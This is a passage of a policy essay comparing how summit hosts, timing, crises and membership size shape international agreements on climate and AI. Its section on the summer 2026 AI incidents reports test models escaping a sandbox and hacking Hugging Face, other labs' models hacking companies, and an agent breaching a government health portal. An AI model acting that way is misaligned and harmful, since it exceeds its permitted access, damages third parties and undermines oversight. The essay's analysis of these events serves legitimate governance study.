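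Cancún is still the best evidence that the host's skill matters because, as Monheim stresses, the large powers had backed much the same terms at Copenhagen a year earlier. However, Mexico also inherited Copenhagen's compromise. Monheim's research lacks a case where success was followed by failure on the same question, and the climate summits in Belém and Antalya come close to providing one. Brazil got a text that left out fossil fuels adopted in 2025, and Türkiye and Australia failed to get one adopted in 2026. Learning cannot explain the difference, since the later hosts could draw on Brazil's experience, but poor management might. The EU's position had also hardened, so the host was not the only thing that changed.

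The Seoul commitments are a smaller example of the convener's effect. Several companies published safety frameworks just before the deadline, though no great power had demanded it. But publishing was a small burden compared with the promises to pause that some of them later dropped.

None of the three explanations fits the UN panel well. The panel went ahead despite American opposition because the General Assembly decides by vote, so that rule mattered more than the host's skill, great-power interests or crisis.

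### Conveners who choose easy moments

A government that can choose when to call a meeting will often wait until it expects to succeed. ODI, a British think tank, observes that effective agreements often reflect political trends already present in key states. Good results may therefore follow a meeting even if it contributed nothing to them.

Suppose any host gets an agreement 90 percent of the time when the main powers nearly agree, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A cautious government that calls 80 of its 100 meetings on nearly settled subjects can expect 74 agreements, while a bolder one that calls only 20 of its 100 on such subjects can expect 26. The cautious government looks almost three times as skilful, although both run their meetings equally well. Choosing when to call a meeting is a useful skill, but it doesn't change what any government is willing to accept.

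The coal alliance fits this pattern, since its founders had already decided to give up coal power. Bletchley partly fits it too, because the G7 and the White House were already working on AI. COP hosts have less freedom. In November 2013, France was confirmed as host of the 2015 summit. Obama and Xi announced their joint position a year later, and France could hardly have counted on it.

Koremenos (2015), in *The Role of State Leadership in the Incidence of International Governance*, asks why powerful states lead some negotiations, such as those on arms control, but not others, such as those on human rights. By leading, she means writing the first draft and controlling later ones. She argues that this depends on the obstacles to agreement, especially whether states want different versions of a deal and whether they also need to coordinate their actions.

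If strong states draft the agreements they care about most, middle powers are left with subjects that strong states neglect or resist. The Netherlands and South Korea took up military AI partly because the existing talks were stuck. Their difficulties may therefore make them look like worse hosts than they are, just as good timing can make a host look better.

### Rules after disasters

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), makes the fullest case for the crisis explanation. It argues that neither better-designed summits nor clearer principles can resolve a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players. The United States has no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a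 trained model. Middle powers want access to AI more than strict rules. Most regulators lack the staff and computing power to test frontier models themselves.

A crisis could make doing nothing worse than cooperating. The opportunity would be short, because attention fades and the old interests return. The paper supports this with three case studies.

In the 2007–08 financial crisis, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and banks failed in several major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to act. Regulators understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. Governments later adopted the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board at the London summit, and it still coordinates financial regulators. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but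 had little say in the new rules.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but governments agreed on few new international rules, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. They also credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target hospitals and similar services. However, UN experts had already developed norms for conduct in cyberspace in 2015.

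COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. It was worse than either of the other crises and affected every country. Yet governments disagreed about its origin, competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response. The pandemic agreement that followed left commitments on vaccines and funding vague or non-binding.

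From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all major powers alike, its cause is clear, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions that can act already exist. They therefore advise governments to draft agreements in advance. American-led negotiators, for example, had a draft amendment to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments agreed to one in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies.

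Three cases are a small sample for a theory with four conditions. All three are also crises, so they cannot show how often governments agree on rules without one. The Paris Agreement was not a response to any one climate disaster, and the UN created its AI panel before the incidents of 2026.

The advice to prepare also gives conveners more to do than the pessimism about summits might suggest, because someone has to bring governments together to discuss the drafts. Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the paper, sees a role for Britain's G20 presidency. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China.

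### The AI incidents of summer 2026

Four months after the Chatham House paper, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had hacked companies during tests. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) also records that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

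The Loss of Control Observatory, which receives British government funding, counted over 300 reported incidents in July, nearly twice June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect more people looking for incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

National and regional authorities reacted fairly quickly. According to Dempsey in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, fifteen American state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. He warns that much of the wider activity may be "churn". Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the attack insufficient and opened an investigation.

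In October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for responding to them. OpenAI had already paused the training of its most advanced models in late September, without waiting for an international agreement.

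Governments did much less together. The Finnish and French calls were voluntary, and at Chapel Hill, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, G20 ministers accepted a preference for existing rules. The incidents seem to have changed American domestic policy more than they changed Washington's opposition to international oversight.

This is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues would predict, because most of their conditions were missing. The harm was small and fell mainly on a few companies, and people disagreed about the cause. Critics blamed poor security, and one outside firm, Irregular, had run both Meta's and Google's tests. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other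 third-party impact from misaligned models*.

Dozens of companies led by Nvidia responded to the attack by forming an alliance, within a week of its disclosure, to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them also signed a letter urging Washington not to ban open models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). A campaigner could cite the same attack as a reason to restrict such models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

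Existing institutions helped, but their rules were written for disasters and did not fit this near miss well. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU does not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack even in the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is mainly based on consequences such as deaths, major damage and violations of fundamental rights.

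The summer of 2026 therefore resembles WannaCry more than the financial crisis, so it does not test the claim that a much worse event would produce binding international rules. That claim is also hard to refute, because if a severe crisis produced no such rules, its supporters could say that one of the conditions had been missing, as with COVID-19.

### More members or stronger duties

Conveners often assume that a larger group will accept only weaker duties. The best-known model of this trade-off between breadth and depth is by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with an example in which eleven countries pollute the same water and vote on one limit for all members.

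Suppose the cleanest of eleven countries wants to emit 10 tonnes a year, the next 20, and so on up to 110. Under majority voting, members adopt the limit the middle member prefers. If all eleven join, the limit is 60 tonnes each. If only the five cleanest join, the limit is stricter, at 30 tonnes each.

However, the smaller group may reduce water pollution less. Without a treaty, the eleven countries emit 660 tonnes in total. If no country raises its emissions to the limit, the treaty of eleven removes 150 tonnes, because the five dirtiest countries must each cut their emissions to 60. The treaty of five removes only 30. But the dirtiest countries can refuse to join, since a vote does not bind a state that has not signed.

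Gilligan's main criticism is that the trade-off arises only if every member has the same limit. If a treaty can set a different duty for each country, adding a reluctant one need not weaken the others' duties and may even deepen cooperation. The Kyoto Protocol set different targets for different countries, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own. Most AI declarations use the same wording for every government, whether or not it has a frontier developer. This may be one reason the language on severe risk faded as the AI summits gained endorsers, though the changes of host and of American government explain it at least as well.

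In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. More countries ratified treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes. They conclude that governments do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

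REAIM's endorsements dropped as its text became more specific, which fits their first result. Their finding on monitoring is harder to apply to AI because, as they acknowledge, the hardest problems may never reach negotiation or produce a treaty. If the United States and China would walk out over inspections, there would be no treaty with inspections for such a dataset to include.

Other research supports starting small and expanding later. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off applies to initial agreements among large groups but not to follow-up ones. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses an economic model to suggest that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones, and that a small coalition can grow large. But neither paper is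 about frontier AI, where the states that stay out at first may be the ones that matter most.

### How AI differs from climate for a convener

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, suggest that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce AI's main risks, whereas a climate agreement needs many more emitters. A small group should find it easier to bargain, but if one member refuses, the convener cannot proceed without it. The United States and China also see AI as a source of economic and military advantage over each other.

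China and the United States have more similar domestic rules than their diplomacy suggests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that China and some American states both require developers to report serious incidents quickly. A convener might find it easier to align such rules than to negotiate a limit on development.

Companies also hold much of the information that governments need. Governments can estimate another country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites, but they depend on developers to learn what a frontier model can do and when it has failed. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about its breach, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Csernatoni (2026)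 argues in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that the companies retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. A chair could therefore learn in private what every government would accept, as Tallberg describes, and still not know how dangerous the models are.

Secrecy makes AI agreements hard to verify. A satellite can show whether a coal power station is running and can find a large data centre, but it cannot show which model the data centre is training or whether the developer has tested that model. Inspectors would need access to information that companies keep secret for commercial reasons and governments for military reasons.

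AI also changes faster. Under the Paris Agreement, countries update their targets every five years, while AI companies release new models every few months. A limit based on the abilities of today's models may be outdated before the next summit, so conveners have more reason to agree on procedures, such as testing and reporting, that can apply to later models too.

Climate negotiators can take a disagreement back to the UN convention, but AI has no treaty body to interpret or follow up what governments sign. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, yet Roberts and colleagues note that the EU moved to ban facial recognition while China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to apply it by the time Roberts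 and colleagues wrote. The researchers would rather strengthen existing institutions and the links between them than create an ambitious new one.

How much a country loses by acting alone depends on the action. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut and shares the benefit with everyone, though cheap solar power has reduced the expense. A country can test AI models at modest cost and learn something useful about its own risks, whatever others do. A country that stops developing frontier AI on its own risks much more, because rivals may take the lead.

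It may also do less good than it seems. If five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 percent. If four stop and the fifth carries on as before, the chance falls to 2 percent. But if the fifth takes over the others' customers and engineers, expands and becomes less careful, its risk might rise to 8 percent, and most of the benefit would be lost.
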